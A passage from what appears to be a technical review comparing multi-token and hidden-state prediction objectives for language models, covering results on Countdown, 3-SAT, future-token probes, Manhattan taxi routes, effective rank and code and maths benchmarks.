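| Objective | Horizon 1 | Horizon 3 or 4 | Horizon 7 or 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate heads, one transformer layer each | – | 51.4% | 58.1% |
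| Separate heads, linear | – | 55.8% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 modules | 47.8% | 55.4% | 55.1% |
| LightMTP, one later state | 50.6% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| LightMTP, all states up to the horizon | 50.1% | 54.0% | 56.1% |

Next-token training reaches 46.4 per cent. A longer horizon again helps almost every method, and the simplest heads do best. LightMTP's single-state version comes within 2.2 points of them while adding 1.2 million parameters instead of 75 million.

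The backward-model version of future summary prediction averaged only 34.9 per cent over three runs, which ended at 39.2, 17.7 and 47.7 per cent. Accuracy became unstable late in training in two of them. The average is therefore a poor guide to what the objective can achieve when training is stable, but the runs do show that training can be unstable.

The LightMTP experiments test planning more directly by using exhaustive search to check, after each equation, whether the target can still be reached from the remaining numbers. Models trained with LightMTP, Meta's heads or DeepSeek's modules kept the target reachable more often than the next-token model throughout the answer. Their higher scores therefore come at least partly from better early choices, not just from more reliable arithmetic. Models trained with future summary prediction also made better choices at first, but lost the advantage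 in later steps.

Huang and colleagues also tested Countdown, where their next-token model already solved 60.3 per cent of the problems. One extra head barely changed accuracy (60.4 per cent), and six raised it to 64.9 per cent. Across the three papers, next-token training scores from 33.1 to 60.3 per cent. This range is wider than any one paper's gain from a new objective, so scores are comparable only within a paper. The gains are also smaller where the baseline is stronger: 25.6 points at best for Teoh and colleagues, 12.5 for LightMTP and its competitors, and 4.7 for Huang and colleagues. Three papers are too few to establish a trend, but a well-tuned next-token baseline might remove part of the advantage.

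### Logic puzzles and open-ended tasks

The largest gain on a planning problem outside graphs is on Boolean satisfiability. The model receives a logical formula and has to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause holds. In 3-SAT, each clause has three parts, at least one of which must be true. An early assignment can make a later clause impossible to satisfy, so the model again has to account for the whole solution before it outputs the first values.

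Huang and colleagues report an accuracy of 10.4 per cent for next-token training, 28.2 per cent with one extra head, 69.5 per cent with two and 87.5 per cent with six. Accuracy dipped to 63.1 per cent with three extra heads, but the overall improvement is far larger than any they found on Countdown. The same objective can evidently be decisive on one search problem and make almost no difference on another, even when the same researchers train the models.

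All these tasks have answers that a program can check against a fixed goal. *Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead studies tasks in which the model has to invent something. In one, the model learns a graph of parents and children and must then produce new pairs of siblings. In others, it has to construct new patterns that obey a hidden rule. An output counts as creative only if it is valid, different from the model's other outputs and absent from the training data.

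Some tasks require a plan that is itself a random choice. To name two siblings, for example, it is easiest to choose a parent first, even if the parent's name comes last in the text. Nagarajan and colleagues found that models tend not to learn this hidden choice from next-token training. Teacherless training and diffusion models, which don't write strictly from left to right, produced more varied and original outputs. Neither method is the same as adding a few heads to an ordinary language model, so the result supports the diagnosis that next-token training is short-sighted more than it supports any particular objective described here.

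## What tests of the hidden states show

Success on a planning problem shows that a model reached the answer, but not where in the network it stored the plan. To examine the hidden states directly, researchers train probes to predict upcoming tokens from them, check whether a model treats different routes to the same place alike, and measure how many directions its vectors use. These tests measure different properties and rank the training objectives differently, and none of them fully tests whether a hidden state is a belief state.

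### What a probe for future tokens can detect

A future-token probe takes the hidden state $h_t$ of a frozen model and predicts the token $i$ places ahead, where $i = 1$ is the next token. Most of these probes are linear, meaning they multiply $h_t$ by a matrix and apply the softmax function. If a linear probe predicts the fifth token ahead better from one model's hidden states than from another's, the first model's states contain more information about that token in an easily readable form.

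The probe predicts each token separately, so, like separate heads, it can't detect information that affects only the joint distribution. At N in the two-bit example, a probe for either bit does equally well whether or not the hidden state records the opening letter. Only a probe that also received the first bit and could combine it with the letter would reveal the difference.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. In an ordinary transformer, only the output head reads the top-layer state $h_t$, so information in $h_t$ about the fifth token ahead has no effect on the generated text unless it changes the next-token probabilities. Lower layers may also contain this information, and later positions can read it there, but a probe on the top layer doesn't test this. Testing it would require editing the lower-layer vectors and checking whether later tokens change, which neither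 of the two large probe comparisons below does.

At least the first problem does not arise at the centre of a path-star graph, because the prompt fully determines the path and each node can be predicted separately. In the problem with three arms and the path 12, 5, 22, 18, the last node is a weak test because 18 appears in the prompt just before 12 and the model can copy it. Nodes 5 and 22 are more informative, because a probe can get them right only about a third of the time if the hidden state contains no information about which arm is correct.

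The Belief State Transformer (BST) gives some evidence without a probe. When it generates a path, its next-token head receives only the hidden state and a constant vector for the empty suffix. A BST that reliably solves these graphs must therefore record the first step in the hidden state at the centre. It need not record the second step there, because it can look up that edge later, although the previous-token loss trains it to record both. Hu and colleagues also describe the BST's vectors as significantly better embeddings (vectors that summarise a text for use by other programs) than those of other transformers.

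### Twenty tokens ahead in short stories

Teoh and colleagues compared five objectives on TinyStories. They trained eight-layer models for 100,000 steps and froze them. They then trained a linear probe on each model for every offset from 1 to 20, using the same stories for another 20,000 steps. They tested separate heads, joint multi-token prediction (JTP) and next-latent prediction (NextLat) at horizons of one and eight. They report each probe's loss relative to that of a probe on a model trained only on next tokens.

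At an offset of 1, the probes did clearly worse on the BST, separate heads and JTP than on the next-token model. Their performance on both separate heads and JTP also fell sharply as the offset grew. Probes on NextLat matched those on the next-token model at an offset of 1 and gave the best predictions at large offsets, with either horizon.

The long-range result with a horizon of one is the most interesting, because probes found more information about tokens as far as 20 places ahead even though the model was never trained to predict a token more than two places ahead. The theory predicts this if each hidden state has to contain information about the next one, which in turn has to contain information about the one after it.

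Further tests link the result to the loss on hidden states. At a horizon of one, models trained with that loss but without the added loss on next-token probabilities gave the best probe results 20 tokens ahead. At a horizon of eight, using both losses worked best. Teoh and colleagues also tried training the predicted state on the actual next token instead of the model's own probabilities. This made upcoming tokens noticeably harder to read at a horizon of one but had little effect at eight.

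The comparison at an offset of 1 puts separate heads and the BST at a disadvantage. For separate heads, the probe reads the trunk's output, before the additional transformer layer used to predict the next token. If the models follow the same layout as the paper's 1.3-billion-parameter ones, whose parameter counts imply a trunk one layer shorter, the probe reads the output of only seven of the eight layers. The BST's heads also process the forward vector further before predicting a token, in ways a linear probe can't. Some of the apparent drop in next-token accuracy may therefore come from where the probe was attached. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the original BST's own next-token loss on TinyStories was also higher than an ordinary transformer's.

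Better predictions 20 tokens ahead don't necessarily mean that the hidden state contains a plan. If a story is about a dog called Max, the word "Max" is more likely at every later position. All the long-range probes would predict better if they could easily read the characters and topic from the hidden state, even if it contained nothing about how the story will end.

### Anticipation cost

*LightMTP* reports a similar comparison on web text, using 24-layer models with about 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. Its probes also cover offsets 1 to 20 and read the last hidden state. Each offset had up to two million positions, with four fifths used to train the probes and the rest to test them. The positions were the same for every model and came from a part of the dataset that no model had trained on.

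Here the separate heads have either a transformer layer or only a linear map in each extra head. Both versions predict the next token directly from the trunk's output through a linear map, so a probe at an offset of 1 is a fair test. Next-token accuracy still fell for most of the alternative objectives, most clearly for Meta's heads and DeepSeek's modules. This suggests that the drop on TinyStories was partly real.

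At greater distances, the alternative objectives generally made upcoming tokens easier to read from the hidden states than next-token training did. Linear heads had the largest advantage at offsets 2 to 5, but this advantage then shrank, and from an offset of 12 probes did worse on the linear-head model than on the next-token model. LightMTP had a moderate advantage and a smaller loss at an offset of 1.

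The strong result for linear heads is partly a consequence of how they are trained. Each extra head learns a linear map from $h_t$ to a token two, three or four places ahead. A linear probe at the same offset learns the same kind of map, so the experiment largely repeats a task the model trained on. A predictor with its own transformer layer can reach the same accuracy using information that isn't linearly readable, in which case a linear probe would underestimate what $h_t$ contains. LightMTP falls between these two cases because its two-layer network predicts hidden states instead of tokens.

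To compare gains and losses, *LightMTP* introduces the anticipation cost:

$$\text{anticipation cost} = \frac{\Delta \text{Bpb}_{\text{next}}}{\Delta \text{Acc}_{\text{later}}}$$

The numerator is the increase in next-token loss relative to ordinary next-token training, measured in bits per byte of text. The denominator is the gain in the accuracy of probes for later tokens, summed over offsets of at most 10. A low ratio means that the model predicts the next token only slightly worse for each unit of gain in probe accuracy.

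As an example, the numerators can be calculated from the models' byte-level perplexities, which were 1.683 for next-token training, 1.698 for linear heads and 1.684 for LightMTP's single-state version. In base-2 logarithms, the increases over next-token training are 0.0128 bits per byte for linear heads and 0.0009 for LightMTP. If the accuracies at all later offsets rose by a hypothetical total of 8 percentage points with linear heads and 2 with LightMTP, the increases would be 0.0016 and 0.00045 bits per byte for each point. The ratio for linear heads would be more than three times as high, even though their total accuracy gain would be four times as large.

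In the actual results, four LightMTP variants had the lowest costs and linear heads came fifth. The best variant's cost was about a hundredth of that of DeepSeek's modules or future summary prediction. But the ratio can mislead in several ways:

- It rewards methods that change the model very little. LightMTP's single-state version differs from next-token training by 0.001 in perplexity, which is also the standard deviation between runs of the next-token model. Its cost may be practically zero, and the order of the LightMTP variants may be due to chance.
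- A small gain can produce a huge cost. Future summary prediction raised the next-token loss by only 0.0017 bits per byte and DeepSeek's modules by 0.066, yet both had costs of the same order. Future summaries therefore probably have a high cost because they made little more of the future readable, and not because they did much harm.
- A model that improves on both counts has a negative cost, but so does one that gets worse on both.
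- The sum stops at an offset of 10, just before linear heads fall below the next-token model.

I would therefore plot the two quantities against each other instead of dividing them. The results still show that LightMTP makes a moderate amount of future information readable with almost no loss of next-token accuracy. *LightMTP* does not include NextLat in these tests, so they don't show which method has the better tradeoff.

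### Different routes to the same corner

Researchers know the true state on a street map, so they can test whether a model recognises that two histories are equivalent. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, the same turns are useful to both. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues published a dataset of turn-by-turn taxi rides in Manhattan for this kind of test. They found that transformers could predict legal turns almost perfectly and still have an incoherent map, with streets in impossible directions and flyovers across other roads.

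Teoh and colleagues used the random-walk version, which has 91 million sequences and 4.7 billion tokens. The underlying map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They trained 48-layer models for six passes over the data because performance was still improving after one. The alternative objectives did not include the BST, and all had a horizon of eight.

They tested the models' behaviour in four ways:

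1. The next-token test gives the model a true route and counts how often its most probable next turn is legal.
2. For valid trajectories, the model receives a new pair of pickup and drop-off points and must generate a legal route between them.
3. Detour robustness uses the same task, but replaces the model's chosen turn with a random legal one 75 per cent of the time. The model has to work out its new position and still reach the destination.
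4. Sequence compression gives the model two different routes that end at the same corner, with the same destination, and counts how often it produces the same continuation for both.

| Objective | Legal next turn | Valid trajectories | Detour robustness | Sequence compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token prediction | 100% | 97.0% | 85% | 0.65 |
| Separate heads | 100% | 98.1% | 95% | 0.64 |
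| JTP | 100% | 97.1% | 87% | 0.32 |
| NextLat | 100% | 98.7% | 95% | 0.71 |
| True map | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The first column doesn't distinguish the models. Detours are the most useful test for telling them apart. Compared with ordinary route-finding, scores drop by 12 points for next-token training and 10 for JTP, but only 3 to 4 for separate heads and NextLat. When Teoh and colleagues reconstructed a map from each model's routes, NextLat's map had few errors, most of them local.

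NextLat also has the highest compression score, but its lead over next-token training is only 0.06. The paper reports one figure per model without error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of that lead would remain if the models were trained again. Even NextLat produces different continuations in 29 per cent of the pairs.

JTP's sequence compression score of 0.32 doesn't conflict with its guarantee, which covers the next nine tokens at this horizon but applies only to a model whose predictions are exact. Under the guarantee, the hidden state and current token together must distinguish routes with different futures over those nine turns. Sequence compression measures whether the model treats routes with the same future alike. A model with exact predictions would do both. JTP's low score means that its predictions still depend on how the taxi reached the corner, even though its most probable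 turn is always legal.

A model also doesn't need a high compression score to navigate well. JTP has half the compression score of next-token training but does slightly better on valid trajectories and detours. Training with separate heads matches NextLat on detours, though its compression score is no better than that of next-token training. Different continuations can have a harmless cause: the training routes are random walks, so several turns often have similar probabilities, and a tiny difference between two histories can change which turn the model ranks highest.

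Sequence compression can also be misleading, because a model that gave the same continuation for every route to a destination, wherever the taxi was, would score 1.00. The other tests rule out this extreme case, but they don't directly measure whether the model distinguishes between different corners.

All four tests also measure the model's output, and the model can attend to the entire route while writing. A transformer with perfect next-token predictions would score perfectly even if none of its hidden states were belief states. The taxi scores therefore measure how consistently the whole model tracks its position, and are only indirect evidence about $h_t$.

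Zhong and colleagues compared hidden states directly in their route-finding experiments. In random graphs, extra heads made the states of routes to the same goal more similar even when the routes were at different positions. Sequence compression wouldn't detect this unwanted merging. Zhong and colleagues also found that extra heads made hidden states more consistent on Manhattan taxi routes, whereas Teoh and colleagues found that separate heads did not raise sequence compression in their experiment. Both results can be true, because two hidden states can become more similar and still lead to different turns.

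### The effective rank of hidden states

Teoh and colleagues also measured how many directions the taxi models' hidden states use. They collected the vectors from 256 sequences of 256 tokens into one large matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_i$, which describe how strongly the vectors extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

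If four singular values are equal, the effective rank is 4. If one accounts for 97 per cent of the total and the other three for 1 per cent each, the effective rank is about 1.2. The taxi models' vectors have 384 numbers, so their effective rank can be at most 384.

| Objective | Effective rank of hidden states | Sequence compression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token prediction | 160.1 | 0.65 |
| Separate heads | 57.7 | 0.64 |
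| JTP | 215.8 | 0.32 |
| NextLat | 52.7 | 0.71 |

Teoh and colleagues interpret a low rank as good compression, since a map with a few thousand corners should need only a modest number of dimensions. The results for NextLat and JTP fit this interpretation. The model with separate heads is an exception, because its hidden states have nearly as low a rank as NextLat's, yet it is no better than the next-token model at treating equivalent routes alike.

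This is possible because effective rank doesn't count distinct states. A model could place all 4,580 corners at different points on a circle, which takes only two dimensions. The rank would still be 2 if the model placed each corner at a thousand slightly different points on that circle, depending on the route. A large component shared by all the vectors also lowers the effective rank, unless the calculation removes it first. A low value shows that the vectors vary mainly along a few directions, but doesn't show that the model has discarded irrelevant history or kept everything relevant.

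The measurements also come from different places in the models: the final hidden states for next-token training and NextLat, the vectors just before the attention in the Fetch module for JTP, and the output of the next-token head for separate heads. Because next-token training and NextLat are measured at the same place, the large gap between them (160.1 against 52.7) is easier to interpret than the small one between separate heads and NextLat.

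### The effective rank of the output map

By contrast, *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026), by the first author of the NextLat paper, treats a low rank as a problem. It measures the effective rank of the output map, which is the matrix that turns a hidden state into vocabulary scores, combined with the scaling factors applied just before it. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, the effective rank was 496 after next-token training and 131 after training with three DeepSeek-style modules, a difference Teoh calls a collapse.

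The taxi experiment measures the rank of the hidden states the network produces, which can differ from the rank of the output map, a property of the network's parameters. For example, suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, $(a, b)$. If $a$ and $b$ vary independently but the output map uses only $a$, the states have rank 2 and the map has rank 1. If $b$ is always zero but the map can use both numbers, the states have rank 1 and the map has rank 2.

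A hidden state can be a belief state even when the output map has low rank. At N in the two-bit example, a belief state must record whether the letter was A or B, but the next-token probabilities are the same for both. The output map must therefore ignore the direction in which the hidden state records the letter. The map's rank describes how many directions of the hidden state substantially affect token scores, and is not direct evidence of how much information about the future the state contains.

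To explain the fall to 131, Teoh splits the training signal of each extra module into two parts. Let $p$ be the module's prediction for a token, $q$ the model's own next-token prediction for the same token once the intervening text is known, and $x$ the token that actually came, written as a vector with a single 1. If $W$ is the output matrix, the gradient at the module's hidden state is

$$W^{\top}(p - x) = W^{\top}(p - q) + W^{\top}(q - x).$$

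The first part on the right pulls the module's prediction towards the one the model itself makes later. The second, called the residual, contains the error in that later prediction and the random variation in which token appeared. A variant called Soft-MTP removes the residual from the training signal to the modules and the trunk, but still trains the output matrix on the actual tokens. Another, KL-MTP, trains the modules, trunk and output matrix only to match the model's own predictions.

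| Extra objective | Extra signal to the output matrix | Extra signal to modules and trunk | Effective rank of output map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 496 |
| Standard multi-token prediction | Actual tokens | Actual tokens | 131 |
| KL-MTP | Model's own predictions | Model's own predictions | 321 |
| Soft-MTP | Actual tokens | Model's own predictions | 437 |

Standard training and Soft-MTP send the same kind of signal to the output matrix, so the difference between 131 and 437 must come from the signal to the modules and trunk. Soft-MTP and KL-MTP differ only in the signal to the output matrix. Teoh attributes the smaller difference between their results to a shortcut in KL-MTP, which can bring the two predictions together by making the output matrix less sensitive to the directions in which their hidden states differ.

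In a separate test of how the two parts of the signal affect next-token prediction, Teoh moved the trunk's hidden states one step in the direction favoured by each part and recomputed the next-token loss with the output head frozen. Steps along the first part lowered the loss and steps along the residual raised it, throughout training and at all four model sizes. This may help explain why probes recover next-token information less well after training with extra heads or modules. The test doesn't reproduce a real update, though, because the optimiser changes shared parameters rather than the hidden states directly.

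It is less clear whether the low rank of the output map itself does harm. Standard multi-token training has the lowest rank and the worst next-token perplexity of the four, but KL-MTP and Soft-MTP have the same perplexity on held-out web text despite ranks of 321 and 437. This rank is more useful as a sign that the extra objective has strongly altered the next-token predictor than as a measure of how well that predictor performs. The taxi ranks can't serve as a benchmark for it, since those models have a different width, task and type of extra head. Neither paper reports both kinds of rank for the same model.

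### Equal data, parameters and computation

Few of these comparisons change only the objective. The table shows how far the alternatives differ from the model they are compared with.

| Comparison | Training data | Parameters during training | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyStories probes | Equal | More, especially for the BST | More |
| LightMTP probes | 0.6 to 20.7% more | 0.3 to 10.9% more | 4 to 55% more GPU time |
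| Taxi routes | Equal | More, especially for separate heads | More |
| Output map, next-token against standard multi-token | Equal | 8% more | 26% more per token |
| Output map, standard multi-token against Soft-MTP | Equal | Equal | Equal |

In the LightMTP experiments, Meta's heads and DeepSeek's modules had the largest increases in computation, so too little training can't explain their worse next-token results. The GPU time for future summary prediction doesn't include training the backward model. On TinyStories and the taxi routes, NextLat's extra computation could explain part of its advantage over next-token training, but not its advantage over the BST, which takes far more computation than NextLat.

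Only the comparison between standard multi-token training and Soft-MTP holds data, parameters and computation equal. It provides good evidence that the residual signal reduces the rank of the output map, but both objectives use DeepSeek-style modules and neither has a belief-state guarantee. No test here controls all three for the objectives that do have one.

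## Effects on language-model benchmarks

On standard benchmarks, language models trained to predict more than the next token often write better programs and sometimes solve more mathematics problems. Their scores on multiple-choice questions barely change, and their next-token predictions on ordinary text usually get slightly worse. The effects also depend on model size. The gains that made these objectives popular came from models with many billions of parameters, whereas most later comparisons use models of about one billion.

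### Meta's results on code

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, on at least 91 billion tokens of code. They tested them on two collections of short Python exercises, MBPP and HumanEval. The usual score, pass@1, is the percentage of exercises a model solves in one attempt, and pass@100 is the percentage it solves at least once in 100 attempts. The smaller multi-token models did worse than next-token models with the same number of parameters, and the larger ones did better. The 13-billion-parameter multi-token model solved 17 per cent more MBPP exercises and 12 per cent more HumanEval exercises than its next-token counterpart. These are relative gains, so a rise from 30 to 35 per cent would count as 17 per cent more. According to *LightMTP*, Meta's extra heads hurt performance in models with fewer than roughly 3 billion parameters.

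The 7-billion-parameter models had the most detailed tests, which also included introductory problems from a harder collection, APPS. The table gives their pass@1 scores.

| Training data | Horizon | MBPP | HumanEval | APPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 billion tokens | 0 (next token only) | 30.0 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| | 1 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 2.1 |
| | 3 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 1.6 |
| | 5 | 31.9 | 20.6 | 3.5 |
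| | 7 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 trillion tokens (four passes) | 0 | 40.7 | 31.7 | 5.4 |
| | 3 | 43.1 | 31.6 | 4.3 |
| 314 billion bytes | 0 (next byte only) | 19.3 | 18.1 | 0.1 |
| | 7 | 32.3 | 21.8 | 1.2 |
| | 31 | 23.0 | 17.2 | 0.6 |

The best-known result is the rise from 30.0 to 33.8 on MBPP at a horizon of three. The same model's 1.2-point gain on HumanEval is much less certain, because it amounts to only two of the 164 exercises. On APPS, this model did worse than the next-token model in one attempt but better in 100 (19.9 against 17.4). Its pass@100 was also higher on MBPP (76.9 against 73.7) and HumanEval (66.1 against 62.0). The extra heads therefore seem to help a model find a correct program among many varied attempts more reliably than they improve a single attempt.

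Two choices by Gloeckle and colleagues somewhat inflate the scores. They used each model's test scores to set its sampling temperature, which controls how random the attempts are. This benefits every model. They also used the test scores to pick the best horizon, so the best of four multi-token results was compared with a single baseline.

After longer training, with four passes over the same data, the advantage on MBPP shrank from 3.8 to 2.4 points, and the advantage on HumanEval pass@1 disappeared.

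The byte-level models improved far more. With a horizon of seven bytes, the model solved 67 per cent more MBPP exercises than the next-byte model. Gloeckle and colleagues take this as evidence that predicting one small unit at a time makes a model concentrate on local patterns. The 314 billion training bytes correspond to about 116 billion tokens, so eight bytes cover only about three tokens. Much of the gain may therefore come from compensating for the very short target of next-byte prediction, a problem tokenized models don't have. The eight-byte model scored 32.3 on MBPP, above the 30.0 of the tokenized next-token model, which trained on 1.7 times as much data, but it scored lower on HumanEval and APPS.

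Gloeckle and colleagues also fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on competitive programming problems. The models did best when they were pre-trained with four prediction heads, then fine-tuned on next-token prediction alone with the extra heads removed. The benefit must therefore come from what the rest of the network learned during pre-training.

Their results on mathematics are less encouraging. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 7-billion-parameter models trained on 200 billion tokens of ordinary text did clearly better with a horizon of one than with next-token training. After 500 billion tokens the order had reversed, and a horizon of three was worse at both points. On summarisation tests, both horizons outperformed next-token training at both points, but by less after 500 billion tokens. One explanation is that extra heads help a model learn some things sooner, and next-token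 training catches up given enough text. Three comparisons at one model size are weak evidence for this, though, and DeepSeek found gains after more than a trillion tokens.

### DeepSeek's trial models

Before training DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek tested its multi-token module on two smaller models. Like DeepSeek-V3, both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One has 15.7 billion parameters (2.4 billion active) and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other has 228.7 billion (20.9 billion active) and was trained on 540 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained each model once with a single module (a horizon of one) and once without it. It discarded the module after training, so the compared models are the same size at inference.

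| Test | Smaller model, without → with module | Larger model, without → with module |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text prediction, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.729 → 0.729 | 0.658 → 0.657 |
| HumanEval (code) | 20.7 → 26.8 | 44.5 → 53.7 |
| MBPP (code) | 35.8 → 36.8 | 61.6 → 62.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.4 → 31.4 | 72.3 → 74.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 10.7 → 12.6 | 38.6 → 39.8 |
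| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 39.0 → 41.4 | 70.0 → 70.7 |
| DROP (reading and counting) | 39.2 → 41.3 | 68.5 → 70.6 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 50.0 → 53.3 | 67.5 → 66.6 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 56.9 → 57.7 | 67.0 → 67.3 |
| NaturalQuestions (facts) | 22.7 → 22.3 | 27.2 → 28.5 |

The module improved code and mathematics scores at both scales without making text prediction worse. The HumanEval gains amount to only 10 more solved exercises for the smaller model and 15 more for the larger one, and MBPP scores hardly changed. HumanEval scores can also change for reasons unrelated to predicting further ahead. When DeepSeek changed only how a model of the larger size distributes work among its experts, its HumanEval score rose from 40.2 to 46.3.

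DeepSeek reports one run per setting, so consistent results across the table are better evidence than any single row. All but two scores rose or stayed the same, and those two fell by less than a point. The gains on GSM8K and MATH were smaller in the larger model, but that model also trained on fewer tokens and started from much higher scores, so we can't tell from these results how the benefit changes with size.

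### Code and mathematics at about a billion parameters

According to Meta's results, extra heads should hurt a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *LightMTP* reports a more mixed picture. For its code experiments, it mixed about 10 per cent Python into the training text and then fine-tuned every model on MBPP's own training problems. The scores below are the percentages solved in at least one of five attempts, averaged over three training runs:

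| Objective | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token prediction | 5.0 | 11.4 |
| Meta's heads, one transformer layer each | 4.8 | 13.2 |
| Meta's heads, linear | 6.0 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 modules | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Future summary prediction | 6.6 | 15.6 |
| LightMTP, one later state | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| LightMTP, all states up to the horizon | 6.9 | 16.4 |

The test has only 90 problems, so a gap of five points is four or five problems. But the standard deviation between runs after fine-tuning was only 0.5 points for linear heads and 1.2 for next-token training, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. Both versions of Meta's heads scored higher than next-token training on this test, although they did worse on general language tests.

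*LightMTP* suggests that predicting ahead helps a model keep its code locally consistent. An undefined name, a syntax error or a similar fault appeared in 13.8 per cent of the next-token model's failed programs, compared with 10.5 to 12.5 per cent for models trained on the other objectives that could write working code. But the next-token figure had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, larger than any of these differences. For every objective, the most common failure was a program that ran and gave the wrong answer.

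GSM8K is a poor test for these models because they can solve very few of its problems. With five attempts and a required answer format, next-token training scored 4.9 per cent (standard deviation 1.4) and the best alternative, single-state LightMTP, scored 5.7 per cent (standard deviation 1.1). Every model scores about 40 per cent on a looser measure that accepts the right number anywhere in the output, but most of those matches are probably numbers that happened to appear in the working.

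### Multiple-choice tests and perplexity

In a typical multiple-choice test, the model computes the probability of each given answer, and the most probable one counts as its choice. The model scores each word of an answer using the answer's earlier words as input and doesn't have to write anything itself, so any benefit from planning a long answer would be hard to detect. On six tests of roughly this kind, the 7-billion-parameter language model with a horizon of one did as well as one trained on next-token prediction, and the model with a horizon of three did slightly worse. Gloeckle and colleagues reasonably consider such tests unsuitable for measuring how well a model generates text, but people who mainly want better scores on them have little reason to add the heads.

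Three later papers measured both perplexity on web text and average accuracy on general tests. In each row, the first number is for next-token training and the second for the alternative.

| Paper and objective | Perplexity on web text | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teoh and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | | |
| Separate heads, horizon 1 | 10.52 → 10.90 | 58.82 → 58.73 |
| Separate heads, horizon 2 | 10.52 → 11.00 | 58.82 → 58.69 |
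| JTP, horizon 1 | 10.52 → 11.08 | 58.82 → 58.83 |
| NextLat, horizon 1 | 10.52 → 10.83 | 58.82 → 58.79 |
| NextLat, horizon 2 | 10.52 → 10.88 | 58.82 → 59.21 |
| *LightMTP*, about 1.5 billion parameters (perplexity per byte) | | |
| Meta's heads, one transformer layer each | 1.683 → 1.712 | 40.43 → 39.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 modules | 1.683 → 1.762 | 40.43 → 35.81 |
| Future summary prediction | 1.683 → 1.685 | 40.43 → 40.25 |
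| LightMTP, all states up to the horizon | 1.683 → 1.683 | 40.43 → 40.30 |
| Teoh, 1.2 billion parameters | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 modules | 10.57 → 10.89 | 56.75 → 56.80 |

No alternative beat next-token training on perplexity, which is unsurprising because next-token training optimizes only what perplexity measures. NextLat and LightMTP, which predict hidden states, came closer to its perplexity than the token-based methods in the same papers.

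NextLat's lead of 0.39 points in average accuracy over next-token training is too small to rely on. It scored higher on five of the eight tests and lower on three. For a score near 60 per cent on a 1,000-question test, the choice of questions alone produces a standard error of about 1.5 points. For an average over eight such tests, the standard error is about half a point. Comparing models on the same questions removes part of that error, but the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs. Teoh and colleagues call the improvements modest and inconsistent across tasks.

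LAMBADA, one of the eight benchmarks, tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage when that word can be guessed only from the wider context. NextLat with a horizon of two lowered perplexity on LAMBADA from 20.26 to 17.83, and separate heads with the same horizon lowered it to 18.34, even though both did worse on web text. An objective can thus make a model worse at predicting the average next token but better at predicting words that depend on distant context. This improvement is not reliable, since Meta's heads raised LAMBADA perplexity from 16.00 to 18.66 in the LightMTP experiments.

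The poor result for DeepSeek's modules in the LightMTP paper probably reflects that paper's setup more than the modules' design. The standard deviation of LAMBADA perplexity across runs with the modules was 11.4, compared with less than 1 for the other objectives in their standard form. When Teoh trained a similar-sized model with the same number of modules and the same overall weight on their loss, average accuracy did not fall. Assuming between four and five bytes per token, the modules increased Teoh's next-token loss by about 0.01 bits per byte, compared with 0.066 in the LightMTP experiments. Neither paper reproduces DeepSeek's choice of one module with a low weight.

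### Easier targets and gradual training

Zuhri and colleagues proposed training models to predict the order of upcoming tokens, and tested this objective on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They report better overall results on standard language benchmarks than with next-token training or multi-token heads, and better results on code and mathematics after continued training on those subjects. Few other papers claim a general improvement that includes multiple-choice tests for models with several billion parameters.

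Mahajan and colleagues tested future summary prediction at up to 8 billion parameters and report gains over both next-token and multi-token training in mathematics, reasoning and code. The learned summaries also require training a backward model, so a next-token model given the same total computation could have trained for about twice as long. Comparing the methods on equal data therefore favours the summaries. The version in the LightMTP paper, which uses a smaller prediction head and a different loss, lost almost no next-token accuracy at 1.4 billion parameters and did well on MBPP after fine-tuning, which supports the reported gains in code.

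*Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2025) varied the number of tokens that small models predicted at once during training. A forward curriculum, which starts with the next token and gradually adds later ones, helped the models benefit from the extra prediction heads and left those heads usable for faster generation. A reverse curriculum, which starts with several tokens and ends with one, produced stronger next-token performance and better text, but the extra heads no longer sped up generation.

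The reverse curriculum resembles two training recipes used for larger models. DeepSeek lowered the weight of its extra loss from 0.3 to 0.1 late in training, and Meta got its best result on competitive programming by dropping the extra heads before fine-tuning. In all three cases, training starts with more emphasis on predicting further ahead and then shifts toward next-token prediction. If the extra objective mainly helps a model learn useful features, it makes sense to reduce that objective once the model has learned them, but a direct test would need to vary only the timing.

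### What each comparison holds equal

Some of the disagreement between papers comes from what they mean by a fair comparison.

| Comparison | Place of the extra predictors | Weight of the extra loss | Training tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gloeckle and colleagues | Replace layers of the trunk | 1 for each extra token | Equal |
| DeepSeek's trial models | Added above the full trunk | 0.3, then 0.1, in DeepSeek-V3 itself | Equal |
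| *LightMTP* | Added above the full trunk | 1 | Up to 21% more for larger predictors |
| Teoh | Added above the full trunk | 1 for the average of three modules | Equal |

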